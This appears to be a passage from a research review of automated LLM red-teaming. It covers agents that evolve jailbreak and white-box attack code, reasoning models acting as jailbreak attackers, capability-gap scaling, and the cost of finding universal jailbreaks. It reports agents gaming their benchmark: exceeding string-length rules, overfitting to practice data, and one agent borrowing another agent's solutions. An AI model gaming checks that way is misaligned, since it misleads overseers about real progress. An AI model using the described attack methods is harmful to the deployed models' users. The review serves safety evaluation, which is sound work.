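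All the systems described so far run on a fixed program written by researchers. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) instead had an agent try to improve the program itself. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, could edit one file that contained all the code for generating attacks. It started with nine known techniques.

In each cycle, the agent reads the results of the last one, forms a hypothesis about why the score changed, and edits the file. A separate program that it can't change then runs the attacks for five minutes and computes a score:

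score = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories covered + targets covered)

The software keeps an edit if the score rises and undoes it otherwise. The four smaller terms discourage the agent from repeating one successful trick, a problem Perez and colleagues encountered when they rewarded only success.

Three models from different companies judge each answer, which counts as a success if at least two of them rate it as one. The team first gave the judges the StrongREJECT instructions, but they counted many answers as successes that discussed the topic without helping anyone do harm. With new instructions to check whether an answer gave actual help, the share of reported successes that human labels confirmed rose from 66.5% to 91.3%.

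To test whether rewriting the program mattered, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. In the last 13 cycles, an agent that could only adjust numerical settings averaged 46% success. One that could also add written templates for new techniques averaged 64%, and one that could change anything in the file averaged 79%. The last two had much closer peak success rates (83% and 85%), and the experiment used only one target, so the benefit of letting the agent change anything is less certain than the benefit of letting it add techniques.

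AutoRISE finds jailbreaks once and then reuses them. The team tested it on four mid-range models in one run and on two better-defended models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, in another. Together the runs took about 15.4 hours and cost $115.85 in model fees, mostly for judging. The first run found 579 jailbreaks for $41.07, or about 7 cents each. The second found 258 for $74.78, or about 29 cents each. The team kept 200 prompts from each run to try on other models.

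The first set succeeded 40.0% of the time on average against five models that neither run had attacked, compared with 23.0% for the best of eight existing collections. Its success rate on GPT-5.4 was only 3%. The set that AutoRISE had developed against GPT-5.4 reached only 12.2% on that model and 8.5% on the related GPT-5.2. Every prompt in that set had worked during discovery, but when the team sent them again, only about 29% of those that had broken GPT-5.4 did so again.

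The nine starting techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time against the better-defended pair. The agent made progress only after writing two further techniques, which produced 97% of that run's jailbreaks. Both were new to the program, but other researchers had already published similar attacks.

### Claudini: an agent that writes search algorithms

AutoRISE's programs still produce ordinary prompts. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had agents improve white-box attacks.

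These attacks add a short string to the input and adjust it until the model produces an output the attacker has chosen. The search tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log *p*(next piece of the chosen output | input, string, earlier pieces)

The loss is low when the model assigns the chosen output a high probability. GCG, the white-box method that Chao and colleagues compared with PAIR, uses gradients to estimate which replacements in the string would lower the loss. It then tests the promising ones and keeps the best. Researchers have since published more than 30 variations and alternatives.

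The team gave an agent the code and results of 33 such methods. The agent then repeated four steps without human help:

1. It read the existing methods and their scores.
2. It devised a new method and wrote the code.
3. It submitted the code for a test with a fixed budget of computation, so that a method couldn't win by running longer.
4. It studied the result, and the new method joined the collection.

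In the main experiment, the chosen outputs were random sequences of ten tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Random sequences have no meaning to exploit, so a good score should reflect a better search. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its methods on three small open models over 100 experiments. For comparison, the team tuned the settings of each of the 25 best existing methods with 100 trials of Optuna, a standard optimisation program. The sixth version Claude produced beat the best tuned method, and the 82nd reached a loss about ten times lower.

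The team then tested the best methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. Each of 50 tests gave the model an ordinary instruction from its user and some untrusted text containing the attack. An attack succeeded if the model ignored the user and printed a preset, harmless word. Claude's best method succeeded in all 50 tests and the best tuned baseline in 82%, even though Claude had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. Making a model print one word is easier than making an agent carry out a chain of actions, so this result shows that the search is powerful, but not that it could take over a working assistant.

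A separate run against an open safety classifier also produced attacks that outperformed the existing ones.

#### Four agents compared

Three other agents attempted the random-sequence task on one of the small models, Qwen-2.5-7B. They used GPT-5.5 and two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The table gives the loss (lower is better) of each agent's best method on the sequences the agent practised on and on new ones.

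| Method's author | Practice loss | Loss on new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Same existing method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Kimi and Claude were effectively tied and had independently arrived at the same central idea. Kimi's methods also reached 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, while GPT-5.5's best reached 92%. On the 8-billion-parameter version of that model, Kimi led Claude by 92% to 84%.

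#### How much the agents relied on earlier work

Claude and GPT-5.5 did far worse when the team took away the library and left them only GCG and an internet connection. Claude's lowest practice loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, which is worse than Optuna achieved by tuning an existing method, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Claude found one published improvement online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

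Most of Claude's versions differed from an earlier version only in their settings, and the largest advances came from merging parts of two or more published methods. The new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as randomly changing the string after a long period without progress. Claude was also recombining known methods, but with the feedback that Bugnot's blind pairs lacked. It too abandoned its first combination before finding a better one.

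The team suspects that the set-up limited the agent's originality, because the agent could learn only from complete attack runs, whereas a human researcher would try half-formed ideas and look into why they failed.

#### Gaming the test

The agents sometimes improved their scores without improving their methods. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that the string could be longer than the output it had to produce, so the agent could start from a string that already contained that output. This gave an almost perfect loss of 0.04 on new sequences, but the same method did worse than the tuned baseline on Meta-SecAlign. The team told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison.

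In another run, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions. It then began using longer strings than the rules allowed, searching for random starting points that happened to score well, and starting each run from the previous best answer. Its practice score improved greatly, but its score on unseen requests did not. GPT-5.5 also discovered that a Claude agent was working on the same machines and tried to build on that agent's solutions, so the team stopped GPT-5.5's run and restarted it from an earlier point. Without tests on unseen cases and people checking the logs, some of this would have been mistaken for progress.

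Claudini's other main limit is that its methods need the target's weights, so they work directly on open-weight models but not on a commercial chatbot. The team cited this limit when it decided that the code was safe to publish.

### Messier problems and closed targets

Claudini's agents had working code, a clear score and a ready-made library. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents much less to start with. It collected 75 defences that other researchers had designed to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly to matter to a person but enough to fool the software. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images so that the classifier's accuracy fell by more than half.

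Of the 75 defences, 24 came from a teaching course, with code written to be easy to follow. The other 51 came from real research projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the research defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the course defences (54%) and more of the research defences (21%).

Most failures came before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form and could compute gradients through 22 of them, but broke only 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Claudini's agents faced no such obstacles, which probably explains part of their success. They also used models about a year newer, and coding agents have improved so much since March 2025 that Carlini's percentages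 are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Later work applied agent-led research to targets whose weights the attacker can't see. In Mao, Qian and colleagues' *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 looked for weaknesses in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, while those tools ran on three Chinese models. Before writing each attack, the researcher agent had to state why it should work and what result would disprove that explanation. Explanations that survived repeated tests went into a collection, which the agent used to write a single attack for each new task.

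These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for AutoRISE, the best of five rival methods. Removing the requirement to say what would disprove an explanation lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points. Combining two related explanations in one attack raised the rate by 4 and 6 points on two sets of tasks but lowered it by 7 on the third.

The rival methods may have been weak, since replaying the attacks that came with the three sets of tasks would have averaged 37%. They had also developed their attacks with a different model, Qwen 3.7 Max, so Mao and colleagues reran their own method with Qwen against one target, leaving out AutoRISE. Their method's lead over the best remaining rival disappeared on one set of tasks, shrank to 1 point on another and was still about 11 points on the third, so some of the original advantage had come from using a stronger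 attacker model.

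## Which models make effective attackers, and does safety training hold them back?

Mao and colleagues' method lost much of its lead when they switched to a different attacker model, so the choice of attacker can matter as much as the software around it. A useful attacker must be able to find a jailbreak and willing to look for one. Safety training might make a model less willing, but the success rate alone doesn't measure this, because a refusal to attack and a failed attack both count as failures.

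### Four reasoning models against nine targets

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested how well off-the-shelf models attack other models with very little software to guide them. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in a scratchpad before replying: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. They left the attackers' safety training in place.

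Each attacker received a system prompt that the target couldn't see. It contained one harmful goal and advice on persuasion and handling refusals. The attacker then held a ten-turn conversation with a target that could see all earlier turns. Unlike in PAIR or TAP, the attacker received no scores during the conversation, so it had to judge its progress from the target's replies.

The nine targets included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 4 Sonnet. With 70 goals in seven fields, from cybercrime to poisons, the experiment produced 4 × 9 × 70 × 10 = 25,200 replies. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. On a sample of 100 replies, the judges' average scores closely matched those of the three researchers. The team couldn't check every reply for accuracy, so some replies that scored 5 may have been wrong.

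### What the 97% figure counts

The paper's headline is an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of 70 goals. A goal counted as a success if any of the four attackers got a reply with the maximum score from any of the nine targets. Each goal was tried in 36 conversations, with 360 replies in total.

Only 2.3% to 7.9% of individual replies reached the maximum, depending on the field. If each reply had an independent 2.3% chance of reaching it, at least one of the 360 replies for a goal would do so more than 99.9% of the time. Replies within a conversation aren't independent, but a figure near 100% isn't surprising with this many attempts.

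The results for each attacker are more informative. In the table, a goal counts as achieved if at least one of the nine targets gave a maximum-score reply. Each attacker received 6,300 replies in total.

| Attacker | Goals achieved | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.70 | 801 |
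| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

The targets differed even more. DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximum-score reply to at least one attacker on 90% of goals, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B on 71.43%, and GPT-4o on 61.43%. o4-mini did so on 34.29%, Llama 3.1 70B on 32.86%, and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%, or two of the 70 goals.

### How much the attackers added

In a control experiment, the team put the 70 goals to each target directly. The average harm score across the targets was below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3, which did worst, gave answers with the maximum harm score for only three goals. The attackers elicited higher harm scores than these direct requests did, but they also had ten turns.

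Claude 4 Sonnet's average score on the direct requests (0.46) was the third highest, not far below DeepSeek-V3's (0.52). Those scores did not predict that DeepSeek-V3 would give way on 63 goals and Claude 4 Sonnet on two. Mia and colleagues' warning about judging models by their refusals of plain requests applies here too.

A second control tested whether reasoning mattered. The team gave the same system prompt to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it replies, and had it pursue ten randomly chosen goals against all nine targets. Of the 900 replies, 4 (0.4%) reached the maximum score. That is well below the 2.3% to 7.9% of single replies that did so in the main experiment, which is a fairer comparison than the 97.14%.

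Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to a high success rate, but one model and ten goals are weak evidence for that. As an attacker, DeepSeek-V3 achieved a higher average harm score (0.89) than Qwen3 235B (0.55), even though Qwen3 is a reasoning model. Crescendo also worked well with GPT-4, which predates reasoning models, but Crescendo's software did more to structure the attack. Reasoning may replace some of that structure without being necessary.

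Hagendorff and colleagues refined the attackers' system prompt through extensive testing and did not publish it. The attackers didn't seem able to succeed when the prompt contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. Their persuasive strategies, most often flattery, largely matched those suggested in the prompt. The team argues that reasoning models put jailbreaking within reach of non-experts. That seems right for non-experts who already have a good prompt, but a skilled person has to write it first.

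### Refusal or incompetence?

The attackers' own safety training showed most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. It sometimes recognised that it had jailbroken the target, cited ethical or safety limits, and stopped. By then the target had already given the harmful answer, so stopping prevented little. R1 still achieved more goals than any other attacker. Its average harm score was lower than Grok 3 Mini's, partly because Grok kept pressing for more detail after it had succeeded.

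Attacker models can stop early for reasons other than safety training. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually thanked the target after one success and made no further requests, apparently because it treated the task as complete. R1 also used some later turns to summarise what the target had said.

Qwen3's failures are harder to classify. It often told the target which questions it planned to ask or explained its strategy, although the system prompt prohibited this, and this helped targets to recognise the attack. At other times it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. Safety training could have caused this, or the model may have failed to keep track of complicated instructions. The team didn't test the same model with its refusals removed, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-3.5's weaker results as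 PAIR's attacker.

In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical safety, Claude Sonnet was used to attack a Claude target. It refused more often as the conversation continued, although its instructions described it as a red-teaming researcher. The software did not check for refusals and sent them to the target as user messages, which made the scores for the third and fourth turns unreliable.

On the second turn, the only one with clean data, the target gave unsafe answers 49.4% of the time with Claude as the attacker, compared with 28.3% with GPT-4o mini. Claude was therefore the better attacker when it took part, but it did not take part reliably.

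Researchers can also mistake other failures for refusals. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which tested models at breaking into a computer system, reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet. A later check of the logs showed that all of these "refusals" were capacity failures in Anthropic's service. In the study's 400 runs, all of which described the task as authorised security testing, none of the four models refused because of the request's content.

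How often safety-trained models refuse to attack other models seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) report in *ATTCK-R* that most refuse, which leaves researchers dependent on whichever compliant model is available. But Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the attacks for both AutoRISE and Claudini, and in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) Claude Sonnet 4.6 developed attacks on AI agents without human guidance.

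*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) showed that people can persuade most refusal-trained models to attack other models. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model followed researchers' instructions to write training data that made another model misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its developers would not want.

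Safety training therefore makes some attackers unreliable, but it doesn't take capable attackers out of reach, least of all open-weight ones that anyone can retrain. (Whether models ought to refuse this work is a separate question.)

### Is there an "alignment regression"?

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude more broadly that as models get better at reasoning, they also get better at undermining the safety training of other models. They call this an alignment regression. Each new generation could make earlier, less capable models less safe, and the security of deployed models as a whole could decline.

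Their experiment supports part of this argument. Reasoning models released in 2025 broke many widely used targets, including some of their own generation. However, the study could not show a trend across generations, because it tested only four attackers from roughly the same period. The largest gap between them, from 12.86% for Qwen3 to 90% for R1, had more to do with how the models behaved as attackers than with when they were released.

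The more resistant targets don't fit the argument well. Claude 4 Sonnet belongs to the same generation as the attackers, and the attacks succeeded against it on two goals. Llama 3.1 70B came out in 2024, before any of the attackers, so it should have been one of the easier targets, but it resisted the attacks better than the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B.

Tests on later models also found large differences between developers. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) developed attacks on an open-weight OpenAI model and then tried 40 of them on each of several commercial models. The attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time against both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 15.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The larger Claude model was no harder to break than the smaller one, and the paper attributes resistance to the method of safety training rather than to model size.

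They never adjusted the attacks to the commercial models, so their results measure how well existing attacks transfer, not what a determined attacker could achieve. Franco's attackers, which could adapt, had confirmed successes on 8.5% of goals against the later Opus 4.8.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* found a similar spread for attacks on agents. Attacks developed on GPT-5.1 worked 60.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 35.9% on GPT-5.4, but only 4.0% and 5.5% on two Claude models. Claude also served as the attacker, so one developer's models were both the hardest to break and capable of breaking others. How safe a model is as a target is evidently a poor predictor of how safe it is as an attacker.

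These studies lend support to the claim that a target whose defences stay the same becomes easier to break as attackers improve. None of them shows that models' own alignment is getting worse, which is what the word "regression" suggests. Developers can offset the improvement in attackers by strengthening newer models, but that doesn't protect older models that people still use.

### Measuring the capability gap

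Testing the narrower claim requires many more than four attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. (Panfilov also led the work on Claudini.) They first retrained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing requests, so that differences between attackers would reflect ability rather than willingness.

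Removing the refusals changed a model's score by at most four percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general ability in subjects from physics to law. But some models lost up to 18 points on a separate test of following instructions, so the retrained models may have been slightly worse attackers than the originals would have been if they had not refused.

The 29 targets kept their safety training and included commercial models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attackers used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a one-shot persuasion method on 50 goals from HarmBench, with about 25 attempts per goal. The analysis used the most successful method for each attacker-target pair.

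An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. Targets with higher scores were generally harder to break. The researchers therefore looked at the difference between the two scores, the capability gap, which they defined using the logit function:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target scores higher. On the logit scale, an improvement from 20% to 30% is 0.54, and one from 89% to 99% is 2.50. Simple subtraction would treat the two improvements as equal, although the second eliminates ten of every eleven remaining errors.

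For each target, Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a line relating the gap to the attack success rate:

logit(success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

This gives an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages. The slope, *k*, determines how quickly the success rate changes with the capability gap. The intercept, *b*, determines the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, so it partly reflects how well the developer has protected the target.

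#### Reading the curve

The fitted values for Llama 3.3 70B, which scores about 60% on MMLU-Pro, were *k* = 1.54 and *b* = 1.23. An attacker with the same score has a gap of 0, so the logit of its success rate is 1.23, which corresponds to 77%. For an attacker one unit behind, the logit is 1.23 − 1.54 = −0.31, or 42%.

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Predicted share of goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
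| 17% | −2 | 14% |
| 36% | −1 | 42% |
| 60% | 0 | 77% |
| 80% | +1 | 94% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the best attacker in the study scored 62%.

The intercepts varied widely between targets. By the same calculation, an attacker as capable as its target should achieve 95% of goals against Qwen 2.5 32B but under 2% against Llama 2 7B. The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were so much harder to break than their scores implied that the researchers treated them as exceptions. Llama 2 is also known for refusing harmless requests, so some of its resistance made it less useful. Panfilov and colleagues say that the capability gap governs attack success, but these intercepts suggest that the target's training can matter just as much.

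### What makes a model good at attacking

Attack success correlated most strongly with MMLU-Pro scores in the social sciences and humanities, such as psychology and philosophy, and less with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers draw on an understanding of people, as human con artists do, and they recommend that developers test models' ability to persuade and manipulate. But capable models do better at nearly everything, so all the correlations were high, and multiple-choice psychology questions don't test persuasion.

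*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also found that more capable models were better attackers, but it points to a different skill. The researchers believe that the models' success goes together with ability in other areas of cybersecurity. Gemini 4 Argon did better than weaker attackers partly because it was better at making the attacker's action look like a necessary part of the user's task. The two findings needn't conflict, because a jailbreak often means talking a model out of a refusal, while a prompt injection on an agent depends more on understanding how the agent's tools and data fit together.

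A strong attacker also seems to matter more than a strong judge in the attack loop. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied the judge that scored their attempts. Better judges were more reliable at picking out the most promising prompt, but they hardly changed the chance that at least one of 25 prompts worked.

Crescendo beat PAIR in its creators' tests but did worse than PAIR and TAP in this study. The choice of attacker may also explain this difference, since Panfilov and colleagues credit much of Crescendo's earlier success to GPT-4, the attacker in those tests.

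### What the curve predicts

Panfilov and colleagues predict that people who test models by hand will succeed less often as target models become more capable. They represented a human tester as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, so the capability gap between attacker and target becomes negative once the target passes that score.

How fast a human tester's success rate falls is less certain. The forecast uses what the researchers describe as the median line, with *k* = 1.73 and an intercept of *b* = −0.79. But most of the individual intercepts listed in the paper's appendix are positive. Without the four exceptional Llama models, which the forecast also leaves out, the median listed values are *k* = 1.45 and *b* = 1.23. Against a target that scores 95%, the published line gives a human tester an 11% success rate, while the appendix medians give 53%. Both lines slope downwards,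 but they imply very different dates for when testing by hand stops being useful.

A person's ability to attack isn't really fixed, either. Human testers learn from each success, share what they find and can use AI models themselves. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people, unlike the attacks in their study, apply a discovery made on one goal to the next.

Open-weight attackers, by contrast, are predicted to become more successful against a deployed model over time. The deployed model's score stays the same until its developer replaces it, while anyone can download a newer open-weight model and remove its refusals. In the Llama 3.3 70B example, replacing an attacker that scores 36% with one that scores 60% raises the predicted success rate against the same target from 42% to 77%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers re-test their existing systems whenever someone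 releases a much stronger open-weight model, and that they measure how well a new model attacks others before releasing it.

The team repeated the PAIR tests on ClearHarm, a collection of requests related to catastrophic risks, and stronger attackers again did better. The attackers succeeded more often on ClearHarm than on HarmBench.

### Where newer models may not fit

Apart from the Llama models, which were exceptions, the curve was least accurate for the most capable targets. It explained about 80% of the variation in success rates between attackers for several Qwen 2.5 models, but only about 30% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attacker in the study was weaker than these commercial models, so the team had no data on how the models fare against equally capable attackers. The combined curve for the Qwen 2.5 family still came close to the success rates against commercial reasoning models,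 which suggests that the general trend extended to them.

MMLU-Pro may also be a poor measure of newer models. When two models score around 90%, a difference of a point or two could be noise, but it changes the logit gap more than it would in the middle of the scale. MMLU-Pro also doesn't measure how much safety training a target has had, and the large differences between Claude, GPT and Gemini models in later studies suggest that this matters a great deal.

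The predicted success rates don't carry over well from one study to another. By Panfilov's fit, an attacker as capable as Llama 3.1 70B should achieve 82% of goals against it. Hagendorff's four attackers, all released later, together achieved 32.86%. Hagendorff and colleagues required step-by-step guidance that a layperson could follow and gave each attacker one conversation per goal, while Panfilov and colleagues allowed about 25 attempts with each of several methods. Those differences could explain the lower figure, so the fit is more useful for ranking attackers than for predicting how often one will succeed under other conditions.

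Specialised training could break the link between general ability and attack ability. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained its in-house attacker by reinforcement learning, giving it higher rewards for drawing more harmful answers from the target. Panfilov and colleagues accept that such training could turn a weak model into a strong attacker without raising its exam scores. When they wrote, though, attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones.

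## How much does an automated attack cost?

An attack that works once in a hundred attempts may still be worth running if each attempt costs a cent. Success rates alone can't show this, so some researchers also report the average cost per success:

cost per success = average spending per attempt / success rate

At one cent per attempt and a success rate of 1%, each success costs $1.

The 42 automated attacks in *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cost $2.80 in model fees, or about 6.7 cents each. The attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, started with harmless questions and worked toward a harmful goal over up to 15 turns. It tried seven goals on each of six targets, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The attacking model accounted for 31% of the fees. The rest covered the targets' usage, because anyone who attacks a commercial model pays for everything it reads and writes.

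The cost per success depends on how success is defined. Under the lenient standard, 41 attacks succeeded at 6.8 cents each, because an answer needed only one of three qualities: completeness, real values instead of placeholders, or steps that someone could follow. The strict standard required all three, and 33 attacks met it at 8.5 cents each. These figures come from the run with the most strict successes out of three. The worst run had 28, which works out to 10 cents each if its total cost was the same.

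The bill also leaves out the three judge models, which debated each answer over two rounds. Their scores steered the attacker during the conversation, so a real attacker would have to pay for something similar. In the AutoRISE experiments, judging made up most of the fees. In a small pilot, AMT-X's judges wrongly counted as successes about 36% of the answers that people had rated harmless, so some of the successes may not be real.

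The average cost of a few cents mostly reflects easy combinations of goal and target. Attacks on Mistral's model took 1.3 turns on average, while those on GPT-5.2 took 4.7. The attacker failed by the lenient standard only when it asked GPT-5.2 about biological agents, and that attempt used all 15 turns. The other goals included a burglary guide and investment advice that could help someone manipulate a market.

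### What the success rate hides

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who asks two models to defame a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, both models have a success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) included the attacker's effort when they evaluated a defence they had trained into Llama 3.1 8B. They measured effort in a unit that suited each attack, such as turns or attempts, and calculated the effort per success with and without the defence. Their Defense Robustness Index is the effort per success with the defence divided by the effort per success without it. It ranged from 3.1 to 122 across seven attacks.

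In the case with an index of 122, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, about a fiftyfold drop. The attacker also spent more than twice as much effort on the average goal, which success rates alone don't measure. But 1.7% is only 2 of 120 goals, and a third success would have lowered the index to about 80.

In another of their tests, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts per goal. It achieved 90.8% of goals against the original Llama model and 38.3% against the defended one, and the average number of attempts per goal rose from 3.5 to 8.0. By the formula above, the attacker needed about 4 attempts per success against the original model and 21 against the defended one. The defense cut the success rate by a little more than half but increased the attempts needed per success about fivefold.

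For a commercial model, the number of calls matters for a reason besides money, because each call gives the company another chance to notice the attack and step in. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore reduce the credit for a success that took many calls:

score = 1 − 0.2 × (extra calls / maximum extra calls)²

A discounted success rate gives less credit to attacks that need more calls. A success on the first call scores 1, a success on the last permitted call scores 0.8, and a failure scores 0. The rate is the average score over all goals. Discounting lowered the success rate of GCG, a white-box attack, from 54.0% to 45.3% against Vicuna, a small open model. It lowered PAIR's from 60% to 48% against Zephyr, another small open model.

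These discounts are hard to interpret. PAIR received the maximum penalty, a fifth of its score, on all three targets, apparently because the software ran all 20 rounds every time. The penalty depends on how much of its own maximum number of calls an attack used, so PAIR lost more for 20 calls than GCG did for up to 250, although 250 calls would give a company far more chances to notice the attack. Menon and Cheng didn't test any detection system, and the plain number of calls is probably more useful than the discounted score.

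### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

With AMT-X, an attacker pays a few cents for one answer to one request. A universal jailbreak is worth more because an attacker can reuse it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding one for leading commercial models.

The team at FAR.AI assembled 67 techniques, adapting most of them from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The other 44 strengthen the request, disguise it or follow up on the target model's first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the team tested a sample. Software generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. All the combinations were fixed in advance, so they did not adapt to the target's answers.

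The 360 harmful goals covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that didn't mention any harmful purpose, and half were openly harmful. (A jailbroken DeepSeek model wrote many of them.) Running all 1,500 combinations on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per target, so the team used three stages:

1. Each combination faced 8 goals in each field. If it worked on at least 4 of the 8, it went forward in that field.
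2. The survivors faced 24 new goals in the field and had to work on at least 12.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 goals in the field. Any that worked on at least 75% of them counted as universal jailbreaks.

The first stage took 60,000 attempts per target and eliminated most of the weak combinations.

The table counts each jailbreak once, even if it was universal in several fields. The average cost is the total spending on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found.

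| Target | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of each | Found among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model, and mostly left out techniques that rarely help. The $58 and $278 are therefore prices for someone who has the right tools but doesn't know which techniques work best. Someone with the expert's experience would pay much less in fees.

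FAR.AI ran the two stronger models at a medium reasoning setting in the first stage and the other two at a high one. This put the stronger models at a slight disadvantage, because models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. Still, no universal jailbreak was found for either of them or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues credit such results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

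### The cost of finding just one

Timm and colleagues separately estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak in a particular field, rather than 63, and stops after finding it. This attacker takes candidates in random order and screens each on 8 goals. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it further, for a total of 103 attempts on that candidate. The team also estimated the cost for an attacker who skips the screen and makes all 103 attempts with every candidate.

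| Field | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

With the screen, the estimates range from $102 to $581 where the search found a jailbreak. Most are higher than the averages of $58 and $278 because they cover one field at a time and include the cost of making sure the jailbreak is reliable. The attacker can spread this cost over many requests. Using a $164 jailbreak 1,000 times would add about 16 cents to the normal price of each request.

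For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in all five fields. This is a statistical lower limit, calculated from searches that found no successes. If 3 in every 1,000 possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Finding none suggests that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, and the fewer that work, the longer an attacker should expect to search.

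The same $14,200 appears wherever the search found nothing, regardless of the model's price or whether the attacker uses a screen, so it is best read as the limit of what this test could measure. The real cost of a random search could be much higher, and the figure doesn't apply to attackers who use different techniques. Timm and colleagues' headline claim that the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold depends on such lower bounds, since the two averages they could measure differ by about a factor of five.

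### How the formula works

The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

In symbols, this is

cost = *c* × [*k* + *s*(*K* − *k*)] × (*V* / *W*) × *d*

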